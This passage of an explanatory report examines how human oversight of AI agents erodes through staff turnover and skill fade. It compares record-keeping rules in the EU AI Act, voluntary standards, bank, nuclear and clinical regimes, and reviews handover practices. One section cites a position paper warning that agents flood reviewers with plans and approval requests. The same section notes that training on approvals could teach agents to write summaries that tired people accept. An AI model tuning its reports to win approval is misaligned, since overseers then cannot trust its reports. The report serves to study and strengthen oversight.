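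Organisations can also learn a lesson and then lose it. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after treating strikes by falling foam as a routine maintenance problem, and the investigators drew parallels with Challenger. In a study of accidents in American coal mines, Madsen (2009) found that companies learned from disasters, including those at other companies, but that the lessons faded. As in the shipyard studies, the forgetting was inferred from results, and a mine can become more dangerous for other reasons, such as the coal becoming harder to reach.

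Organisations seem to remember failures longer than successes. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that knowledge from failed launches depreciated more slowly than knowledge from successful ones. The retailer may therefore remember the night of the double payments longer than what it learned about its agent from years of ordinary refunds.

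### Skills that fade in people who stay

If Ruth could phone Ines, she would learn in a minute why the agent asks for photographs. A phone call would not help a reviewer who has been there from the start and remembers every reason, but has approved so many refund requests that she no longer reads them properly. She has lost a skill, although her team still has its institutional memory. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) makes a similar distinction between knowing why a system works as it does and being able to interpret and maintain it. Rohde argues that plausible output from AI hides the loss of both until something breaks. The paper brings together other people's research and doesn't measure the loss.

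The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the classic version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The failures are likely to be unusual, so handling them takes more skill than the routine work did, but someone who only watches gets no practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and that later generations would not have, which means the organisation eventually loses the skill too.

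Her paper is an argument about control rooms and cockpits and reports no experiment. Automation can also make the whole system safer even if its operators get worse, and flying has become far safer as airlines have automated their cockpits. Some skills also fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is discouraging for the oversight of agents, which consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

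Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

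Lost skill is only one possible cause of this large drop. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors were busier and perhaps more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the original rate and suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may have been less attentive on the days without AI, which would be just as bad for the patient but easier to reverse.

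Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can read, and it keeps asking for approval, so people start approving without much thought. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues add that if vendors treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, future agents would get better at producing summaries that a tired person accepts.

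This is a position paper without new data, and much of its evidence comes from people who used chatbots or wrote essays with AI, who are not the same as people who oversee agents. The training loop in particular is a possibility that nobody has shown to happen. The paper itself answers three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, while an agent asks someone to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
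- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but an explanation helps only a person who is still alert enough to check it, and it can be wrong.
- Better-aligned agents will need less oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make matters worse.

The second reply is the most convincing. The first leaves out that someone who reviews agents all day also gets practice, and may improve. Researchers would need to measure whether the benefit of practice outweighs the effect of fatigue, and the answer could differ between a reviewer who sees a serious fault every week and one who sees none all year.

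Lost alertness and lost knowledge can also call for opposite remedies. Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations include rotating people between tasks to keep them alert. If only one person on a team understands the agent, rotating her to other work would relieve her boredom but leave the team without her knowledge.

### Turnover in teams that oversee AI

The best-documented changes are at AI laboratories, where safety teams test and study models before and after release. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. John Schulman took over the company's alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August. In October OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Aleksander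 Madry, the first head of the team that assesses models for dangerous capabilities, moved to another job in July 2024, and in December 2025 the company was again advertising for someone to lead that work.

*Fortune* reported in August 2024 an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that about half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left, reducing their number from roughly 30 to about 16. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, according to *Platformer*, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to teams that build generative AI.

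None of this shows that oversight got worse. OpenAI said that it was spreading the Superalignment team's work across its research groups, and a safety researcher who sits with the people building a product may catch more problems than one in a separate department. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. But his complaint was about priorities, and it would have been just as serious if nobody had left. To connect the departures to lost knowledge, an outsider would need to know which tests lapsed, or which safety thresholds the remaining staff could no longer explain, and the companies have not published this.

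Poor oversight can also lead to departures rather than result from them. Gipper and colleagues found that when an audit partner left a client early without an obvious reason such as retirement, the accounts from the partner's final year were more likely to need correcting. Some firms had apparently replaced a partner because the audits were bad. Turnover statistics would not distinguish a company that moved an inattentive reviewer off its refund agent from one that lost Ines.

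Those statistics hardly exist for the far more numerous ordinary companies that run agents. The people who review a refund desk's agent usually do it alongside another job, so when one of them leaves, the company may record a vacancy in customer support but not that the agent has lost a reviewer.

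## What laws and standards require to be recorded and handed over

If the EU's AI Act is unchanged in 2030, it will not require the retailer to explain the refund agent to Ruth. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat the departure of experienced staff as a safety issue.

Five questions help show whether a law or standard protects the knowledge an overseer needs: whether an organisation that runs an agent must record the agent's configuration, write down the rationale, name an owner, keep the records for a stated time, and pass knowledge to a successor. The table applies these questions to the AI Act, two voluntary standards and guidance for American banks. The voluntary standards are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The last two rows cover nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy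 Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards, and software in the English health service.

| | Configuration | Rationale | Named owner | Keep records for | Pass on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider of a high-risk system | Yes | For key design choices | The company, with assigned staff roles | Documents 10 years, logs at least 6 months | Only if another company becomes the provider |
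| AI Act, deployer of a high-risk system | No, though some must describe how they use it | No | Must assign competent people to oversight | Logs at least 6 months | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Purpose and assumptions | Documented roles | No stated period | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes | For including or omitting controls | Assigned roles | The organisation decides | No |
| US bank guidance (not enforceable, excludes agents) | For other models | For key modelling choices | For key activities | No stated period | No |
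| IAEA safety standards | Yes | Yes | A design authority inside the operator | As long as the law and the operator's need for knowledge require | Yes, by any suitable method |
| English clinical safety standard for deployers | In part | For safety controls | Yes, a clinician | The life of the system | No, but somebody must fill the post |

The rules in the first five rows cover AI systems or bank models in general, and the nuclear and clinical rules come from older fields. None of them were written specifically for agents that outlast their owners.

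### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety parts of products covered by their own EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). Others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). A refund agent fits neither description, but if the retailer also ran an agent that ranks job applicants, that agent would be high-risk.

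A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. The retailer is only a deployer if it buys its hiring agent, but it is both, with both sets of duties, if Ines built the agent in-house on a vendor's model. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a buyer also becomes a provider if it later puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employee who sets up a general office assistant to screen applicants could therefore make her employer a provider without realising it.

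The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers' technical documentation to include software versions, the design, the oversight measures, relevant changes over the system's life, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The documentation must also cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", which is the closest the Act comes to requiring reasons for a configuration. The retailer would probably have to explain how its agent ranks applicants. It is less clear whether it would have to explain an individual line of the system prompt, because the annex doesn't define a key design choice.

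A provider must keep this documentation for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. The period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so if a hiring agent starts work in January 2028, its provider could have thrown away the original documentation by February 2038, even if the agent is still running. The article also requires the provider to keep the documents available to national authorities, but doesn't mention the provider's own staff. If the provider goes bankrupt, each member state decides how the documents remain available to those authorities.

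The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime. In principle, this would keep someone at the provider watching for as long as the system runs. But the data may come from deployers, and a deployer whose staff no longer know what is normal for the system may have little to report.

### What a deployer must do

Many companies will buy their high-risk agents rather than build them, so the duties most relevant to staff turnover are the deployer's. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Another article, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice faults, override it and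 stop it.

None of this requires a deployer to record its own settings or the reasons for them. Tomasz could set a purchased hiring agent to ignore gaps in employment before 2022 without leaving an explanation, and the retailer would still comply as long as the change fell within the provider's instructions.

A lawyer could argue that the duty to assign competent people implies a handover. If the retailer put Ruth in charge of its hiring agent without telling her anything about it, she would hardly be competent to oversee it. That reading is reasonable, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and a company could point to a general training course. An inspector would find it difficult to prove that the course wasn't enough.

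The duty to stop a dangerous system has a similar weakness. A deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions. An experienced overseer is more likely to have such a reason than a new one, who may see nothing unusual in the same output and carry on without clearly breaking the rule.

Some deployers must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes the process in which they use the system, the oversight measures, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must update it if they consider it out of date. It is the closest thing in the Act to a handover document written by the deployer,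 but it covers risks to the public and doesn't have to explain individual settings. An ordinary employer that buys a hiring agent doesn't have to write one.

Every deployer, including the refund desk, must support its staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment softened this duty and clarified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A general course about language models could satisfy the duty without mentioning order numbers beginning with 7.

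### Six months of logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but nobody has to keep those records that long. Deployers must keep them for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws can change the period; for example, data protection law may require a company to delete personal data sooner.

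Six months is short compared with the gaps that turnover creates. If the refund agent's logs went back only that far, Ruth, after four months in the job, could see two months of activity from before she arrived, and by her seventh month she could see none. If a fault had begun shortly before her first day, she would be losing the records of normal behaviour just as she was learning how to read them. A company could solve this cheaply by keeping daily totals without personal details, but nothing in these articles requires it.

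### When the AI Act's duties start

None of the high-risk duties above applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
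|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III), such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management for providers. The Commission's template for post-market monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, three months before providers of Annex III systems have to comply.

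The exemption for systems already in service matters most for institutional memory. A private company that puts a hiring agent into service in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to write the documentation, and the people who wrote old agents are the most likely to have left. Vendors have been retiring models after one to two years, so the exemption may not last long in practice. But the amended article doesn't say whether moving an agent to a new model counts as a significant change in design, so a company might put off a useful upgrade for fear of losing the exemption.

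The amendment strengthened one handover rule. If a deployer or another company takes over the role of provider, the original provider must cooperate with it. Where relevant, this now explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, giving access for testing, and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". Breaking the rule can lead to a fine. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A list of known failure modes would have helped Ruth greatly. The rule could entitle the retailer to such a list from a software supplier, but it applies only between companies, so it did not require Ruth's predecessor to give her one.

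### Voluntary standards for AI

Under version 1.0 of the NIST framework, published in January 2023, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who is responsible for what, and record each system's purpose and the assumptions behind it. They should also define how people will oversee a system, assign responsibility for switching it off, and plan for its retirement. A companion playbook suggests that the inventory include the names and contact details of the people involved.

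An organisation that did all this would be well prepared for a change of staff. But the framework is voluntary, and it sets no retention period or procedure for replacing the responsible person. A team could document the refund agent's purpose in one sentence ("pays refunds in line with the returns policy"), which wouldn't help Ruth with the midnight rule.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is stricter because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company must assign roles, ensure staff are competent, document the design of its AI systems and keep event logs at least while the systems are in use. It must also justify applying or leaving out each of the standard's listed controls. These justifications explain why the company has a safeguard, such as a logging system, and an auditor wouldn't usually expect them to cover every instruction in a prompt.

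ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause on organisational knowledge. The omission is hard to explain, because ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management, has a similar structure and has included such a clause since its 2015 edition. That clause requires a company to work out what knowledge its operations need, maintain that knowledge and make it available. An annex gives staff turnover as one reason for the clause. A company certified to both standards could extend this requirement to its AI agents, but a company certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement to extend.

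### American banks

For 15 years, the main American guidance on model risk was the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7. It asked banks to document their models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limitations and key assumptions are. It also suggested that a bank's inventory list the people responsible for developing and validating each model. This is close to what Ruth needs, and a bank could check whether its documents are detailed enough by giving them to a newcomer.

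The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaces the letter, SR 11-7. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew the handbook booklet on the subject. Advice that banks should apply SR 11-7 to their agents is therefore out of date.

The new guidance is looser in several ways. It no longer calls for documentation that an unfamiliar reader could understand, and states only that documentation "can help maximize the likelihood of continuity of operations". It describes identifying the people responsible for key activities as sound practice, but no longer suggests listing their names in the inventory. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though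 they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must decide for themselves how to govern their agents. The exclusion is defensible, since validation methods for a statistical credit model don't transfer easily to an agent that writes its own plans. But much of the old advice on documentation would have applied to agents easily, because someone unfamiliar with an agent needs to understand its purpose, limits and assumptions at least as much as they would for a credit model.

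### Nuclear plants

A nuclear power station can run for 60 years or more, so it can outlast the careers of everyone who designed it. The IAEA's safety standards therefore explicitly address managing knowledge. They don't automatically bind every country, but national regulators draw on them widely. They cover civilian plants and didn't apply to the weapons programme that had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

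The standards require the operator to manage knowledge and information as a resource, like money or staff. Designers must justify and document the basis for every item that matters to safety. An engineer who finds a valve that seems too large should be able to look up why the designers chose that size. Retention times for records must reflect the organisation's need for knowledge as well as the law, which suits a long-lived system better than a fixed ten-year period.

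*Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), by the IAEA's safety advisers, recommends that each operator have a design authority, a group formally responsible for understanding the design and approving changes to it. The operator can ask the original manufacturer for detailed advice but can't hand over this responsibility, so it needs its own people who understand the plant well enough to judge that advice. A company that relies on a vendor to explain its AI agent has nobody who can judge the vendor's explanation.

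When a responsible person leaves a nuclear plant, the operator has to consider the effect on safety. IAEA standards require it to identify and analyse organisational changes that could affect safety, including the combined effect of small ones. In Britain, condition 36 of the operating licence requires a nuclear site to have adequate staff and to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. An operator can't refuse a resignation, but it can work out what it would lose and delay other changes until a successor is ready.

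IAEA guidance from 2006 describes a way to decide which departures need attention first. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon she is likely to leave and from 1 to 5 on how critical and hard to replace her knowledge is, then multiply the two scores. An employee who is leaving this year with knowledge nobody else has scores 25, while one with the same knowledge who is ten years from retirement scores 5.

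The method suits an industry where people stay for decades and retire on predictable dates. An agent's author might resign with a month's notice, so a score of 5 would be falsely reassuring. For an agent team, the second number alone is probably the better guide.

Nuclear operators can justify paying specialists for this work because the stakes are so high and each organisation runs only a few plants. A retailer with 40 agents can't create a design authority for each, but it could make one experienced person responsible for understanding several agents and approving changes to them. This would keep the main idea of a design authority at much lower cost.

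### Hospital software

The English health service is a more practical comparison, because hospitals buy ordinary software and have to manage its risks. It has two related standards with legal backing, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. In its 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up notes from conversations between doctors and patients, NHS England tells organisations to comply with both, so the standards already apply to some products built on language models.

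The 2018 versions require each side to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is acceptably safe, and a hazard log. For each hazard, the log records the possible harm, its causes, the controls that reduce it and the remaining risk. The hospital must keep these documents, and the decisions that affected its safety work, in a file for the life of the system.

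A hazard log preserves the rationale for safety controls almost automatically. If the retailer had kept one for the refund agent, it might have contained these two entries:

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Check again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers receive the same refund twice | The payment provider closes its books at midnight | Queue refunds between 23:45 and 00:30 | The provider changes |
| The retailer can't reclaim money from an outside seller | The seller has no proof of damage | Ask for a photograph if the order number begins with 7 | Contracts with sellers change |

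The last column is not part of the standard, though its contents are often obvious from the cause. With this log, Ruth could see in a minute that one rule is obsolete and that the other still matters. She would learn nothing about settings that nobody had connected to a hazard, such as the instruction to stay on the 2028 model.

The standards do more to keep the safety officer's post filled than to preserve what the officer knows. When a hospital's safety officer leaves, the hospital must appoint another qualified clinician, who takes over the file. Neither standard requires the outgoing officer to brief the new one or overlap with them in the post. The new officer may therefore be excellent at managing risk but not know why a particular ward uses the software differently.

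### Why records can outlast the ability to use them

Laws tend to require documents because an inspector can check them. She can see whether a file exists, when it last changed and who signed it, and she can fine a company that has no file. To check whether anyone understands the file, she would have to question staff and know the system well herself.

Investigators and overseers also need documents for different reasons. The AI Act's ten-year retention period lets authorities examine a product after it has caused harm, and an investigator can spend weeks on a single decision with help from experts. An overseer who notices an odd refund has only a few minutes to find the relevant page among several hundred.

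Companies may fail even to find their records. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warned before the AI Act's dates moved that most mid-sized companies have policies for keeping logs but often lack proof that the policies cover the right AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. It also argues that an organisation chart is poor evidence of oversight without a named reviewer and a record of when and how that person should intervene. This is a trade publication's assessment, not a measured result, but it describes a likely consequence of turnover, since logs may survive after the only person who knew how to search them has left.

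### The case against stricter duties

The most immediate objection is the time that reviews take. Suppose a company has 40 agents and must review each one's written record every quarter. At half a day per review, that takes 80 working days a year, more than a third of one person's time. Much of that time would go to agents that draft meeting notes or sort e-mail, whose mistakes do little harm and whose configuration anyone could rebuild in an afternoon.

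European lawmakers have partly accepted this objection. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the amendment, they say that complying with the AI Act is a heavier burden than expected. But they attribute this to late standards and unready national authorities, which is a better reason to delay the Act's duties than to weaken them. Raposo (2026) disagrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment allowed more time without fixing the problem.

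More paperwork could also make oversight worse if it persuades people that somebody has dealt with a risk. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case and a hazard log. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed dangers it should have found, partly because the people who compiled it assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe. They treated the work largely as paperwork. A legal duty to give a reason for every instruction could have a similar result. Staff might ask a language model to invent plausible reasons for old rules, and their successors would have no way to tell the invented reasons from the real ones.

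This is a strong argument against long documents and against demanding reasons that nobody knows, but a weaker one against a short hazard log whose author may write "reason unknown". A successor who reads that entry knows to be careful, and an inspector who found no such entries for a four-year-old configuration would have grounds for suspicion.

The rules fit small organisations poorly. A shop with six employees can't appoint a safety officer, and its owner may be the only person who has worked on the agent. The AI Act lets small and medium-sized providers simplify their technical documentation, and requires quality management in proportion to a provider's size. Article 26 has no such exception for small deployers, though its duties are already light. But small organisations lose more when someone leaves, because they seldom have anyone else who knows the system.

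Lawmakers could base stricter duties on what an agent can do rather than on company size. An agent that can pay out money or reject job applicants might need a named owner, a short hazard log and a documented conversation whenever the owner changes, while one that drafts meeting notes would need none. Hsu and colleagues' proposed record for bank agents would cover the configuration and the owner but not the reasons. The conversation would be the hardest to enforce, because an inspector could check that Tomasz and his successor had met for an hour but not whether Tomasz had mentioned the photographs.

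## Which handover and record-keeping practices work

Legal minimums leave most of a handover's content to the team, which has to decide what Tomasz should pass on and how. The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients every day and researchers can count the mistakes that follow. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on handovers of AI agents.

### Structured handover in hospitals

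I-PASS is a procedure for handing over a patient at the end of a shift. It has five steps in a fixed order, one for each letter of the name. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

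In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) counted errors on children's wards at nine North American hospitals for six months. They introduced the I-PASS handoff program over the next six months, then counted again at the same time of year as the first count. Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback. Research nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

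Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, so the improvement probably didn't come from treating easier patients. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study had no control group. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the other three, the change could have been due to chance, and at two of those the error rate rose. Much of the overall fall came from the two hospitals that initially had the most errors. Without them, the overall fall would have been about 13%.

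*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes extending the programme to 32 hospitals, with outside coaches for 18 months. Trainee doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handovers. This evidence is weaker because the doctors reporting the harm had also taken the training. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells such training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no link to the company analysed the data.

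*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient safety, but notes that almost all the favourable evidence comes from the people who developed I-PASS. Neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients, though they mostly measured outcomes such as length of stay, which a better handover might barely affect. No study reported the programme's cost.

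Other formats have a mixed record. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies of attempts to improve handovers. Errors fell significantly in three of the seven studies that counted them, and harm fell significantly in three of the 16 that measured it. Studies that combined training with a change in procedure or software reported improvements more often than those that tried only one of these. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) was a randomised trial with 18 hospital teams. The teams trained in a structured format handed over about a third more patients than the others. Reviewers found errors in 4.8% of the trained teams' cases and 4.1% of the other teams' cases. With only 20 errors in total, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

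The format also needs upkeep. Six months after a hospital on Long Island introduced I-PASS, an audit found that many doctors weren't using it, and the hospital had to start a new campaign. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgeons still followed I-PASS after 18 months. The study detected no significant change in patients' outcomes. In *Long-term sustainability and adaptation of I-PASS handovers*, Ryan, Logan and Liu (2023) followed ten departments of one hospital for six years and reported that most had implemented I-PASS successfully.

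An agent team could copy the parts of I-PASS that are easiest to adopt, which are the "if this happens, do that" plans and having the receiver repeat back what they heard. It shouldn't expect a form to replace the training and observation that came with it. Starmer and colleagues introduced everything together, so nobody knows which part reduced the errors.

### Why a departure is harder than a shift change

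Of the 42 studies that Allen-Dicker and colleagues reviewed, 32 covered shift changes, and only one covered doctors handing over at the end of a longer block of work. A doctor who takes over for the night has to keep patients safe for about 12 hours, and the colleague who knows them usually comes back in the morning. Ruth, by contrast, took over an agent in its fourth year from someone who will not return.

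The closest medical comparison is the handover of clinic patients from graduating trainee doctors to new ones. *A Seasonal Care Transition Failure* (Young, 2011) describes a doctor who ordered a routine test for prostate cancer in his last month. The result showed that the patient almost certainly had cancer, but the computer sent it to the doctor who had ordered the test. He had already left, and nobody read it. Eight months later the patient returned with back pain, and the cancer had spread.

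Young points out that the new doctor becomes responsible for all the patients at once, may not see some of them for months, and often can't reach the previous doctor. A new overseer has the same problem with instructions that matter only twice a year. Young recommends that departing doctors discuss their riskiest patients in person. For the refund agent, Tomasz should spend five minutes on the returns policy and an hour on the rules that look arbitrary.

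Even a careful list may not ensure that a handover happens. In 2010, 30 graduating doctors at one American programme identified 258 high-risk patients. Staff booked appointments for 97% of them, but only 44% saw the doctor who was supposed to take over.

Golob, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Panel Handoffs for New Interns in Internal Medicine Residency Continuity Clinics*, studied a programme in which departing doctors talked with the new doctors replacing them. New doctors who had this conversation were more satisfied and less likely to report mistakes or near misses than those who didn't, but about as likely to find out later that they hadn't been told something they should have been. These results come from a survey at one university, and doctors weren't assigned at random. Golob and colleagues also cite a national survey in which 34% of programmes had a system for these handovers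 and only 4% assessed how well doctors did them. In *An Intervention to Improve Ambulatory Care Handoffs at the End of Residency*, simple e-mailed instructions increased the number of handovers, though the effect on patients remained unknown.

### Seven practices compared

The table lists the practices roughly from the best supported to the least. The costs are estimates for a small team.

| Practice | What it preserves | What it misses | Cost | How it decays |
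|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handover | Current state, next steps, plans for trouble | Whatever nobody thinks to mention | A few hours per departure, plus training | People drop the format |
| Decision records | Reasons and rejected alternatives | Tacit knowledge | 10–20 minutes per decision | Circumstances change but the text doesn't |
| Overlap and shadowing | Tacit knowledge, and whom to ask | Rare events | Two salaries for some weeks | The successor forgets or leaves |
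| Shared review | A second person's familiarity with changes | Old parts that nobody changes | About 15 minutes per change | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Evaluation set | Past failures that the team can test for again | New kinds of failure | An hour or so per case, plus computing | Expected answers go out of date |
| Takeover drill | The ability to act alone | Faults nobody thought to include | Half a day for two people | Skills fade within months |
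| Review dates | The habit of asking whether a rule still applies | Changes between reviews | A few minutes per instruction | People move the date without checking |

**Decision records.** In 2011 the software developer Michael Nygard proposed that teams keep an architecture decision record for each important design choice. The record is a page or two long and covers the situation, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so newcomers can see what their predecessors tried. The choice of an agent's model version or payment permissions warrants a record of this length, while one sentence is enough to explain most lines of a prompt.

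In the earlier experiment with comments, recorded reasons kept prompts short, but the maintainers were language models. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of record on people. Their project file sets out which changes are risky, what evidence each needs and who must confirm it. Fifteen participants reviewed code changes that agents had helped to prepare, with and without material based on this file. They gave the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the material and 15 of 37 without it. This shows that people can find and apply what a project has written down, but not that they would catch more faults or that the record would still be right three years later.

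When a successor works alongside her predecessor for a while, she can learn things that the predecessor couldn't write down. Audit partners who started work before their predecessors left seem to have taken over smoothly, though their firms also kept the rest of the team. Swapping roles halfway probably helps, because the successor then handles real cases while the predecessor watches and corrects her.

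An overlap between predecessor and successor mainly misses rare events. If something happens at random about twice a year, the chance of seeing it during a two-week overlap is about 7%. Doubling the overlap raises that to only 14%. The predecessor should therefore use old logs to take the successor through rare cases, such as the night of the double payments.

**Shared review.** Having a second person check every change to the agent's configuration can spread knowledge through a team well before anyone resigns. *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compared the files that developers had edited with those they had edited or reviewed. Reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. But someone who has looked at a file may not understand it. A reviewer learns more if she has to explain in her own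 words why the change is needed, and her explanation can then be kept as the written reason for it. Shops whose managers insisted on set procedures coped better with turnover, and a fixed review routine may help in the same way.

**Evaluation sets.** A test can keep a record of a failure after everyone who remembers it has left. After the double payments, Ines could have saved a test case that sends refunds around midnight and checks that each customer receives the money only once. The case should include the date of the incident and the reason for the expected answer. Otherwise Ruth will inherit both a rule and a test that she can't interpret.

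An agent's behaviour varies, so a single run is weak evidence. If the agent breaks a rule in 10% of attempts, one run has a 10% chance of revealing this, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The test set should also include ordinary requests, because a new model may fail at tasks the old one always did well. No study has compared teams with and without such a test set after a change of staff.

In a **takeover drill**, the successor has to find a fault in the agent and stop it without help from the people who built it. Evidence from classrooms suggests that this prepares successors better than spending the same time rereading the documents. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read short passages. A week later, students who had practised recalling a passage remembered 56% of it, and those who had reread it remembered 42%. Remembering a text is much simpler than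 diagnosing an agent, so the benefit may not be the same size for drills.

A drill also tests the records, because every question the successor has to ask reveals a gap in them. The team should run the drill on a copy of the agent that can't move real money. It should also try the real stop procedure at a quiet hour, since the copy may have different permissions. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if it relies on credentials whose theft would disable it, so Ruth should be able to switch the agent off without using the agent's login.

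**Review dates.** A date beside each instruction reminds somebody to check it, but nobody seems to have measured whether this keeps instructions current. Even with careful reviews every six months, an outdated rule stays in place for three months on average. It is often better to tie the review to an event that could make the rule outdated. The midnight rule, for example, should be reviewed on the day the retailer signs with a new payment provider, and the finance department's checklist for changing providers is a good place for the reminder.

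### When records mislead

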